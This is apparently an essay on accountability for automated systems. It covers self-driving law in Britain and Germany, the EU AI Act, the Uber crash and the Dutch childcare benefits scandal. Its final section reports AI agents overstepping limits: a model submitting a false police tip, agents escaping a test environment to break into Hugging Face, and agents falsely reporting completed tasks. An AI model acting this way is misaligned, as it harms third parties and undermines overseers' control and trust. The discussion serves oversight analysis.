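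The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that depends on a watchful person, as Uber's did, cannot pass this test. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible to the regulator for how the vehicle drives.

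Some authorised vehicles will still need a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. She must be inside the vehicle and in a position to control it, but not controlling it, while an authorised self-driving feature is switched on. She then commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven, so if the car runs a red light while she watches a film, she is not guilty of running it. She must still be fit to drive, and she remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance.

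The immunity can end through a "transition demand", in which the vehicle asks her to take control within a set period. The Act requires a signal that she can perceive and a period long enough for her to prepare and take over. The vehicle must drive itself safely until the period ends and deal safely with the situation if she does not respond. Her immunity ends when she takes control or the period runs out, whichever comes first.

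These handover rules closely match the three conditions of responsibility. The signal gives the driver epistemic access, and working controls and the time to use them give her causal power. Because she does not have to watch the road, the law does not require a kind of attention that people cannot sustain. The alarm in Uber's car, which sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, would not have met the requirements for a transition demand.

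The Act does less for people in the positions of Vasquez and McGee. An unauthorised prototype has no user-in-charge, so a test driver is still a driver. The same is true of someone using a system like Autopilot that needs constant supervision. The Act does make it an offence to market such a system in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself, which addresses the complaint in the Benavides case. Most of this is not yet in operation, and in 2025 the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

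### Germany's drivers and technical supervisors

Germany's Road Traffic Act, by contrast, has since 2017 allowed a driver to turn her attention away from the road while a highly or fully automated function is driving. She must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system asks her to, or when she recognises, or obvious circumstances should make her recognise, that the conditions for using the function are no longer met.

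A British user-in-charge can generally wait for the car's signal to take over, but a German driver must sometimes notice a problem without one. For example, a car might leave the motorway without alerting the driver while using a function approved only for motorways. A driver who is answering emails might reasonably miss the road sign but not the traffic lights and pedestrians. German courts will have to decide which problems are obvious to a driver who is allowed to look away from the road.

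Whoever switches on the function also remains the legal driver. If the car injures someone, the law presumes that the driver was at fault unless she proves otherwise. The vehicle's registered keeper is liable even if not at fault. The car must record when control passes between the driver and the system, and this record can help the driver prove that the system never prompted her to take over.

In 2021 Germany added rules for vehicles that need no driver within approved areas. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres from a distance. If the vehicle cannot handle a situation within its rules, such as a lorry blocking its lane, it can propose a manoeuvre for the supervisor to allow or refuse. The supervisor must also respond to the vehicle's fault signals and contact passengers when it has stopped.

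In Baum and Laux's terms, the supervisor is a gate for manoeuvres that need her approval and a switch for the rest of the journey. She does not have to watch continuously, because the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop if it reaches its limits or loses its radio link. The presumption that a driver is at fault does not apply to her, and the keeper's insurance must cover her.

Test vehicles are again the exception. German law requires a driver or an on-site technical supervisor to monitor them permanently. That may be unavoidable, since a test is meant to find out whether a system can do without supervision, but it means the law demands the most sustained attention from the people who oversee the least proven systems.

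| | Must the person watch the road? | Position if she was looking away when the car hit someone |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's test car in Arizona | Yes | Vasquez was convicted of endangerment |
| Tesla's Autopilot in Florida | Yes | The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla |
| Authorised car with a user-in-charge in Britain | No, but she must respond to a transition demand | No driving offence unless the transition period has ended |
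| Car with an automated function in Germany | No, but she must stay ready to take over | Presumed at fault for compensation unless she can show that she was not |
| Driverless vehicle with a technical supervisor in Germany | No, but she must respond to the vehicle's signals | Liable only if a fault of her own is proved |

### How far the AI Act reaches vehicles

An AI safety component of a car can be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but the Act exempts it from most of the duties for high-risk systems. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws in two sections. Section A includes the laws on medical devices, toys and lifts, and Section B includes those on cars, tractors, motorcycles, trains, ships' equipment and aircraft.

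Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024 exempts high-risk systems in Section B products from everything except Article 6(1), which classifies them; Articles 102 to 109, which amend the other product laws; and Article 112, on reviewing the Act. Article 57, on regulatory sandboxes (supervised testing schemes), applies only once the product laws include the AI Act's requirements. The 2026 amendment left cars in Section B and gave machinery a broadly similar arrangement.

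Articles 107 and 109 of the AI Act amend the two main EU laws on approving cars. When the Commission writes detailed rules under those laws for AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account". These include Article 14 on human oversight but not Article 26 on deployers' duties. A carmaker therefore cannot breach Article 14 by selling a car that nobody could oversee effectively, and the Act's fines do not apply. It can breach only the rules the Commission writes, and the Commission has considerable freedom in how it takes the Act's requirements into account.

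The exemption covers the car, not all AI used on the road or by the carmaker. Software used as a safety component in managing road traffic, for instance to control traffic lights, is high-risk under Annex III, so Articles 14 and 26 will apply to it. They will also apply to software that a carmaker uses to rank job applicants. A car's voice assistant is normally not a safety component, so the Act's ordinary transparency rules apply to it.

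EU vehicle law already deals with some of what went wrong in Tempe. New cars must warn distracted drivers, and automated cars that may need a driver must check that the driver is available. But these rules cover the approval of vehicles for the market, and national permits usually govern road tests of prototypes like Uber's.

### Which conditions held in Tempe

Vasquez had causal power, since she could have braked or steered at any time. She had epistemic access to the type of risk, because Uber had trained her to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks. She did not know that Herzberg was there, but only because she was not looking. Boredom weakened her self-control without removing it. She therefore met the conditions to a considerable degree, and it was fair to hold her responsible.

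Managers at Uber also met the conditions for responsibility. They could have kept the second employee, reviewed the recordings or delayed testing until the Volvo's own brakes could work alongside the software. They knew that drivers used phones and that pedestrians crossed the road in the middle of a block, and they didn't have to decide in a few seconds. The engineers who designed the pause in braking knew that it depended on an attentive driver, though they may not have known how rarely anyone checked. Those who removed the second employee may not have known every detail of the braking design. Each group could have asked the other, and a safety manager would have been responsible for making sure they did.

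The AI Act would have changed little, because neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would have applied directly to the car. If they had, Article 14 would have required a design that people could oversee effectively, and it would be hard to argue that an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact met that requirement. Article 26 would have required Uber to give its drivers the necessary support, which might have included a second employee in the car. The articles would not have excused Vasquez for looking away, but they would have given prosecutors and regulators specific duties by which to judge Uber.

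## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: responsibility spread across an institution

Over several years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay childcare benefits they had claimed in good faith. Software chose some of the files, caseworkers reviewed them, managers needed the checks to pay for themselves, and judges upheld the recoveries under a law that parliament had passed. Unlike in Tempe, where the driver was alone in the car, there was no obvious person for investigators to question first.

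### How the model chose files

Dutch parents who work or study can claim back part of their childcare costs, from a third for families with high incomes to 96% for those with low incomes. The tax authority's benefits department pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so a parent may have to return some of the money. In 2013 the department began using a "risk classification model" to decide which new applications and changes to check.

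The best source on how the model worked is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. Staff trained the model on past applications that they had classed as correct or incorrect. The training produced a scorecard that assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery. An applicant's total became a risk score between 0 and 1. Each month, caseworkers received the 100 applications with the highest scores. The department said it checked, in principle, every application above 0.8 and then added the next highest.

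One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The department's director said that being foreign raised the score but could not produce a high score by itself. Foreign applicants must live in the country lawfully to qualify, but no indicator measured that. The regulator concluded that using nationality in this way was unnecessary and discriminatory. Staff dropped the indicator in October 2018, but only because it no longer helped predict errors.

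Caseworkers could not see which indicators had produced a score. They knew only that the software had selected the file, which gave them a reason to look for errors but did not help them find any. A caseworker who noticed many foreign names in her pile could not tell that the scorecard had helped put them there, and might have concluded that foreigners made more mistakes. If the errors she found then became training examples, the model could have learned the same association.

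A high score could delay payment, and the department usually asked the applicant for documents. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the caseworker could then label the applicant a fraudster for even a small error. Parents who asked which document was missing or wrong often got no answer.

### What one small error could cost

*Beslissing op uw aangifte van 19 mei 2020* (Openbaar Ministerie, 2021), a decision by the Dutch public prosecutors, explains that, as the courts then read the law, a family could lose its benefit for a whole year if these checks found a minor gap in the paperwork, even if the childminding agency had caused it. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held that the law allowed no partial recovery and overturned lower-court rulings that disagreed. In October 2019 it changed its position and required the authority to weigh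 the consequences for the parent.

Suppose childcare costs a low-income mother €20,000 a year. The state pays 96%, or €19,200, and she owes the remaining €800 but has proof for only €700 of it. If the authority counted the €19,900 in costs she can prove, her benefit would be €19,104 and she would have to return €96. Under the old reading she had to return all €19,200. A high-income family that made the same mistake would have had to return about €6,700, because it had received less.

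Amnesty International describes a second rule that made this worse. If a parent labelled a fraudster had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authority also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking, and the parent could no longer repay in instalments. Families lost jobs and homes, and some couples separated. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a later parliamentary inquiry, quoted a mother the authority had told to repay €125,000.

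### Harm from the model and harm from the law

The model influenced which families were checked, and the law determined what happened to those that failed. If a Dutch and a foreign mother had both left a signature off a contract, the foreign mother was more likely to lose her benefit because the authority was more likely to check her file. The model caused harm by creating that difference in risk, but under the law either mother would have lost a whole year's benefit if the authority had found the missing signature.

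The model also seems to have selected only a minority of the victims. At 100 files a month, it would have sent caseworkers about 8,400 files between 2013 and the end of 2019. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward. This comparison is rough, because the department may have checked more files in some months, and not everyone who came forward was a victim.

Many families became suspects because of decisions people made. A team set up to fight organised fraud treated all parents who used a suspect childminding agency as suspects. In one case, CAF 11, 280 of 309 parents lost at least one benefit after a check. Government auditors concluded that most of them had no right to the money under the law as the courts then read it, so much of the damage came from officials applying the rules correctly. Staff also searched by nationality. After a warning about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, they investigated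 all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

Ordinary software also caused harm. The authority should have suspended payments during an investigation, but its computer system could only stop them. The staff who used the system could not choose the right action, like the drone overseers who had only one option.

Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. A member of the Tweede Kamer (the lower house of parliament) quoted the State's lawyer as blaming harsh rules, a strict reading of the law, biased conduct and a failure to respond to warnings, a list that does not include an algorithm.

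### Who answered, and how

The political response came first, with a report in December 2020 by a parliamentary committee, the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, titled *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). According to the tax publisher Nextens, the committee found that the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax authority had all failed. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, but it stayed on as a caretaker, and Rutte also led the next cabinet.

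The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). In 2022 it imposed a further €3.7 million fine over FSV, a database of fraud suspicions that covered at least 244,273 people. The fines moved money from one part of the state to another, and the first equalled about 92 of the €30,000 payments the state was making to victims.

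No one was prosecuted. Two state secretaries reported their own tax authority to the prosecutors in May 2020, but the prosecutors declined to investigate in January 2021. An official commits extortion only if she demands money that she knows is not owed, and the officials had followed the case law of the time. On discrimination, the prosecutors accepted that the authority had checked foreign parents more often but found no sign that it had judged their claims more strictly. That is a narrow view of harm, because checking these parents more often also exposed them more often to the risk of failing a check.

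They added that the State is immune from prosecution, since ministers answer to parliament for what it does. Officials share this immunity if they carried out public duties in what they thought was the general interest and not for their own gain.

An appeal court took a harsher view in July 2022, finding a reasonable suspicion that the tax authority had discriminated while using the FSV database, but immunity still prevented a prosecution (Van Rij and De Vries, 2022, *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën*). The legal news site Taxence reports that the court thought the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Lawyers for 87 victims had also filed a complaint against six current and former members of the government, including Rutte (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2021, *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*). None of the six has stood trial.

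The state promised at least €30,000 in compensation to every wrongly accused parent, to avoid long individual assessments. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Payments to them would total at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The ministry said it could not give a number without reassessing every file, and it will not reclaim the money.

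By September 2026 the state had finished nearly all the individual assessments, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Payments for additional damage are slower. The foundation that handles many of these claims settles about 300 a month but would need to settle 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). In October the government sent parliament a bill to clarify the procedure and its deadlines (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

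The harm to children is still coming to light. *Erfenis van onrecht* (Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, 2025) describes the lasting effects on children whom the authorities took from their families. The government had promised to review all these children's files again but is not doing so for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that on 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the State liable to three children of one victim. The court reasoned that the State could foresee that mounting debts would hurt the whole family. It treated the family as an exceptional case, so other children will have to prove their own cases.

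### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of blaming anyone for a result like this "the problem of many hands." So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the outcome.

Thompson preferred to assess each official's responsibility separately and rejected two easier solutions. One is to hold whoever is at the top responsible for everything, even if she knew nothing about it. The other is to hold the whole group responsible, which treats the clerk who objected like the manager who ignored her. For Thompson, an official is responsible if she contributed to the outcome and was neither excusably ignorant nor acting under compulsion. She cannot excuse herself by saying that somebody else would have done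 the same. These criteria are close to the three conditions of Sterz and colleagues.

This problem differs from Matthias's responsibility gap, which arises when nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. Even if the makers and users of Matthias's lift had met and shared what they knew, they could not have predicted which executive it would strand. If the Dutch officials had met in 2014, the staff who trained the model could have said that citizenship affected the score, and the caseworkers could have said that they couldn't see this. The lawyers could have explained that a missing receipt cost a family a year's benefit. Together, they knew enough to foresee what would happen to honest families.

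Amnesty International argues that the model's self-learning algorithm and "black box" character obstructed accountability. The model was a black box to caseworkers, but its scorecards were lists of indicators and points, which staff could read well enough to remove citizenship in 2018. Caseworkers could not understand the model mainly because the authority chose not to show them how it worked, and someone can be held accountable for that choice.

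| People | What they could change | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | They could approve a file or pursue it, but not reduce the amount a parent owed | The parent's documents, but not the reason for the score |
| Staff who trained the model | They could remove an indicator | That foreign citizenship raised the score, though perhaps not what happened to the families |
| Senior officials | They could change how the authority chose and treated suspects | By 2013 or 2014, that the approach could hurt honest parents |
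| Ministers | They could propose a milder law or order a milder practice | Public warnings from advisory bodies in 2016 and 2017, and from the ombudsman in 2017 |
| Judges at the Council of State | They could read the law more mildly, as they did in 2019 | The effect on the parents who appealed |

Nothing suggests that any of these people lacked self-control, since they had months or years to reconsider. The senior officials come closest to meeting all three conditions. Documents from the period refer to an "80/20" approach, in which fraud-fighting would be justified in 80% of cases and the other 20%, "the good ones", would suffer. The officials could argue that the courts upheld the recoveries, and that in 2010 the ombudsman had accepted a group suspension affecting about 1,700 parents. That excuses a mistake about the law, but it does not explain why they accepted that one suspect in five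 would be innocent and provided no quick way to correct the errors.

Van Dam (2020), who chaired the parliamentary committee, said in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* that ministers and top officials had had several opportunities to choose differently. The absence of convictions partly reflects a legal rule that protects officials who act for the State, so it does not show that nobody was responsible.

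Caseworkers had less power and knowledge. A caseworker who followed the rules on a file she could not understand has a good excuse, but not for her own prejudice. Some staff called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

### Can an institution answer?

An organisation can reach a decision that most of its members would reject. Suppose three officials vote separately on whether an indicator predicts errors and whether it is lawful, and their department keeps the indicator only if both votes pass.

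| | Does it predict errors? | Is it lawful? | Would this official keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second official | Yes | No | No |
| Third official | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The department keeps the indicator because each question passes by two votes to one, although two of the three officials would have dropped it. If all three voted honestly and carefully, none of them deserves much blame. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), uses such cases to argue that an organisation can bear more responsibility than its members' shares add up to.

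It makes more sense to hold an organisation answerable than to blame it. An organisation cannot feel guilt, and taxpayers bear the cost of punishing a public one. But it keeps files and can explain the reasons for its rules, apologise, pay compensation and change. Kiener's condition for answering without fault extends easily to the benefits department, which contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against it. A parent could therefore demand an explanation from the department even if every official she had dealt with had behaved properly.

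Demanding an account from an institution achieves little if it will not give a true one, or cannot because it has not kept the evidence. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection regulator that it did not use nationality to select parents for checks. In April 2019 the department's director admitted that its earlier statements had been partly wrong or incomplete. The department had no records of how it trained the model before March 2016, and an employee had deleted searches by nationality, citing privacy rules.

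Institutional answerability also risks replacing individual answerability. The prosecutors relied on ministers' duty to answer to parliament, but ministers change, and the officials who knew most may never have to explain themselves in public. In the debate after the cabinet resigned, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021), one member warned that replacing one or a few people would not solve the problem. That is true of the system, but it is a poor reason not to examine what each of those people did.

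### What the AI Act would have caught

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Childcare benefit probably qualifies, though the Act does not define "essential". An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it only picks files for a person to review, and the tax authority's model scored people on their personal characteristics. Since its own staff trained the model, the authority would probably have been both provider and deployer.

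Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect and what harm they risk. It must also describe its human oversight and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain, and then notify the national supervisory authority of the result. Amnesty International found that the Dutch tax authority had made no such assessment. Had Article 27 applied, someone at the tax authority would have had to set out in writing, before 2013, what a high score would mean for a foreign family.

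An assessment might not have stopped anyone, because the authority does not need approval to go ahead. The officials behind the 80/20 approach had already foreseen harm to honest parents and accepted it. But a document with a date and an author would have made ignorance a much weaker excuse.

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision is based on an Annex III system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and in her view harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. That would have helped parents who could not find out what they had done wrong. But the authority might have replied that the caseworker based her decision on the documents, not the score. Parents could use the CJEU's reasoning in the SCHUFA case to answer this only where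 the score largely determined the result, as it may have when it delayed a payment.

| Failure | Relevant rule | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign citizenship raised the score | Article 10 on data and bias, Article 27 | Probably |
| Caseworkers did not know the reason for a score | Article 14, and Article 26 on trained overseers | Yes, if the training had covered the indicators |
| Parents could not learn what was wrong | Article 86 | In cases that depended on the score |
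| Staff investigated everyone at one agency or of one nationality | None | No, because people chose these groups |
| The €3,000 rule labelled parents as grossly negligent | None | Probably not, because a fixed rule written by people is not AI under the Act |
| A small error cost a year's benefit | None | No, because this came from the law and the courts |

The Act would therefore have addressed most of the model's faults but not the failures that cost families the most money. A trained caseworker who understood every score would still have had to reclaim the full €19,200 from a mother who could not prove that she had paid €100. The caseworker would have had epistemic access but not the power to make the outcome fair.

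Until the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to the systems that public authorities already use, the GDPR's limits on automated decisions matter more. Those limits can cover simple rules like the €3,000 threshold as well as AI. In August 2025 the data protection regulator urged the tax authority to plan how it would test its automated selection tools against them (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025)). The tax authority delivered its plan on 1 December 2025, seven years after it had removed citizenship from the model.

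## AI agents that act without a person at each step

The Dutch caseworkers at least opened the files that the model had picked. Nobody was watching when Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website on 18 July 2026. It was working as an AI agent, which pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own. The people in charge of an agent may set its goal and limits but never see a particular action, or see it only after it has had its effect.

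### A false tip that nobody noticed for ten weeks

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page came from PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information from the public. Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic judged from the transcript that Claude had been producing example content and had not set out to deceive anyone, but said further analysis might change this view.

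The police site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the investigators. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that officials did not explain why the site marked it as spam, so it is unclear whether a safeguard worked or the tip was stopped by chance.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police did not know about it until then. They called the delay "unacceptable" and made the incident public before Anthropic published its report on 9 October.

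The people who wrote the model's instructions knew that it would act on live websites. They prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but did not prohibit submitting forms. They had therefore considered harm to other people's websites, and they could have foreseen that someone might take an invented message seriously. They could not have foreseen this particular page because they had chosen to have the process pick pages at random.

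To stop this tip as it was being sent, someone would have had to be watching the model at 11:27 p.m. Earlier, though, Anthropic's staff could have prohibited all form submissions, excluded public authorities' websites or had the model practise on copies of pages. Anthropic stopped the automated process when it discovered the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, and later cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, although it could have taken both steps in July.

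Anthropic responded as a company by informing the police, briefing the White House and saying it was changing how it trains its models. But the police did not disclose which murder the tip concerned, so the victim's family may not know they have anything to ask about.

### California's case against OpenAI

In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents allegedly took part over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* calls the suit the first by a state over these attacks. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded that OpenAI account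 for the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI called the attack evidence that agents without proper safeguards can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The operator in Matthias's example of the Mars vehicle replies similarly that no command sent the vehicle into the hole. California's complaint is about an earlier decision, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If that is true, the fact that nobody ordered the break-in does not excuse OpenAI.

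The state's main evidence of foreseeability comes from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are incidents the company reported, not confirmed attacks, and only those before July would have warned OpenAI of the risk. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes an admission that may weigh more heavily. After the attack, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, so some people in the company knew of a precaution that others did not take.

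OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI company has identified. This could help the company if the court asks whether it was more careless than its competitors. It does little to show that the attack was unforeseeable, since each company should expect a problem that the whole industry recognises.

California claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The lawsuit names two OpenAI organisations as defendants and includes placeholders for 100 others whom the state may identify later. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of profits gained through that conduct, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each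 violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so the court orders could matter much more than the penalties.

Bonta blames an "internal culture" that put growth before safety. That is a reason to sue the company, but only the people who continued the tests can explain why they did, and a judgment against the company would not necessarily make any of them do so. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* presents the case as a fight over whether developers can be held accountable for what their autonomous systems do. By early December no court appeared to have ruled on it.

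### Why approving every step and reviewing later both fall short

Having a person approve everything an AI agent does fails as a remedy. Baum and colleagues explain why with the example of a research group leader who uses an agent to manage her correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour.

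At 40 items an hour, the agent would handle 320 in an eight-hour day. The researcher acquired it to save time, but checking each item for 30 seconds would take her two hours and 40 minutes. If she went faster, she would soon be approving items without reading them.

She could instead review a sample at the end of each day. If one message in a hundred contains a serious mistake and she reads 16 of the day's 320 messages, she has about a 15% chance of seeing a mistake on any given day, and a little over a 50% chance by the end of a five-day week. By then the agent has already sent about 16 faulty messages, so her review can improve next week's messages but cannot stop these.

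Baum and Laux point out that a person's control depends on whether they can act before the output takes effect, however much time has passed. If the agent holds its replies in an outbox until the researcher reviews them at five o'clock, she can still stop them. That would work for letters of recommendation, but not for arranging a meeting that takes six short messages.

The researcher would miss some harms even if she read every message. In Baum and colleagues' example, the agent declines a meeting because the slot is taken, the topic is minor or the person is unfamiliar. Each refusal is reasonable. But students tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have filled the calendar, so over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision. The researcher would reject this pattern if she saw it. Each decision to forward an unpublished manuscript to a colleague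 may also be reasonable, but after half a dozen such messages, confidential work is circulating more widely than she would have allowed.

### Setting the terms in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge should oversee the agent mostly before and after it acts. They call this anticipatory oversight. Baum and Laux illustrate the idea with a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver can still influence what happens if she can adjust the brakes' sensitivity in advance.

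For an AI agent, the person would write what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, which contains four kinds of instruction.

| Kind of instruction | What it settles | Possible entry for the researcher's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Keep correspondence moving, but put students' research before publicity |
| Limits | What the agent may and may not do | Never send unpublished manuscripts outside the group |
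| Considerations | The values and duties to weigh when no rule decides the case | Supervising students is one of her main duties |
| Escalation triggers | When the agent must stop and ask | Ask before declining a second request from the same student |

The trigger in the last row responds to a pattern that a check of single messages would miss, before a student has lost a whole week of supervision. It also brings back approval of individual actions, but only where the researcher has chosen this in advance. Baum and colleagues therefore see anticipatory oversight as an addition to intervention during the work.

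Managers have long delegated in a similar way, by setting goals beforehand and judging results afterwards. A researcher's human secretary, however, learns much of what matters from working alongside colleagues, and the researcher can ask her whether she sees why a request is important. Baum and colleagues argue that people cannot rely on this with an AI agent, so they have to write down their reasons.

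The researcher can start her agenda from the commitments her job already gives her, such as supervising students and keeping her institution's secrets. These commitments can conflict, as when a student urgently needs help on the day a funder expects a report, so the agenda has to state which one takes priority.

The agent's instructions also have to include the reasons for the rules. If the researcher tells the agent to decline unsolicited requests from the media, it may turn away an old collaborator who now writes for a newspaper. No list of exceptions would cover every such case. If she also tells the agent why she avoids the media (to save time, for example), it has some chance of recognising that this request is different.

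After each period of work, the researcher compares the agent's record with her agenda and revises the agenda. When she sees how many students the agent turned away, she realizes she had a commitment she never wrote down. She adds it to the agenda and checks the next week's record to see whether the change worked. She might also check some actions during the day, look for patterns every month and rewrite the whole agenda when she changes jobs.

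But the students in the first week have already missed their meetings, so anticipatory oversight can also come too late, at least for harms that nobody thought of when writing the agenda. Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft agenda in simulations first, which would catch some of these gaps. Anticipatory oversight is much better suited to work in which early mistakes are small and reversible than to work in which the first mistake may be the worst.

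The software must also make this cycle possible. It must take in reasons without reducing them to a flat list of rules. It must keep a record that a person can read and compare with the agenda, since no one could read a million machine-readable justifications. It must also apply revisions quickly, so that the researcher isn't inspecting messages the agent wrote under old instructions. Technical barriers, such as blocking the agent's access to certain files, help enforce the agenda when the agent does not follow it.

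An agent's own record of its actions can be unreliable. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and others, who deliberately tried to make working agents misbehave and found eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported completing a task when the underlying system showed they had not. The researcher therefore needs a log that the agent does not write itself.

### Four ways to go wrong

Baum and colleagues describe four constellations of responsibility. They apply Kiener's concept of strict moral answerability, under which a person who sets an AI agent to work may owe an answer for what it does even if she is not at fault. Whether she also deserves blame depends on what went wrong.

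| What happened | Example with the researcher's agent | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda was reasonable and she inspected the record, but harm occurred anyway | A confidential draft leaks through an exchange unlike any she had seen | She does, without blame |
| She was negligent in writing, inspecting or revising | She never mentions her students, or stops reading the record | She does, and she is open to blame unless she has an excuse |
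| The system failed to take up or follow a reasonable agenda | She prohibits sending manuscripts, and the agent sends one | The provider |
| Several agents or several people in charge were involved | Two colleagues' agents cancel a student's examination between them | Left open |

One harm can fall under more than one row. If the researcher did everything right and the agent still sent the manuscript, the student whose work it contained may demand an answer from both the researcher and the provider. Baum and colleagues share Kiener's view that one party's responsibility does not reduce another's, so each owes a full answer.

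Providers and users will often dispute whether the instructions were negligent or the system failed. If the researcher wrote "never send unpublished manuscripts", the failure is the provider's. If she wrote "be careful with sensitive documents", the provider can call the instruction vague, and she can reply that any competent assistant would have understood it. To settle this, an investigator would need the exact instructions in force that day and evidence of how the provider had told users to write them.

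The Philadelphia tip raises the same problem. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms, and for ten weeks nobody noticed what the model had done, which points to negligence. But the instructions did prohibit submitting anything destructive, and a false lead in a murder case arguably qualifies. If so, the model failed to apply an adequate instruction. In a separate incident that Anthropic disclosed at the same time, the model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission, which looks more clearly like a failure of the system. Anthropic is responsible in every case because it both built the model and wrote the instructions. If a customer had written them, the distinction between negligence and system failure would determine whom the police should question first.

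The break-in at Hugging Face belongs in the last row. Hundreds of agents took part, and a company was in charge of them. Baum and colleagues exclude both features from their account, which covers one person who supervises one or more agents. They expect that it could be extended with several linked agendas and layers of inspection, but they do not work this out, so their proposal is least developed for the kind of case in which agents have caused the most alarm so far.

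### Paperwork, luck and time

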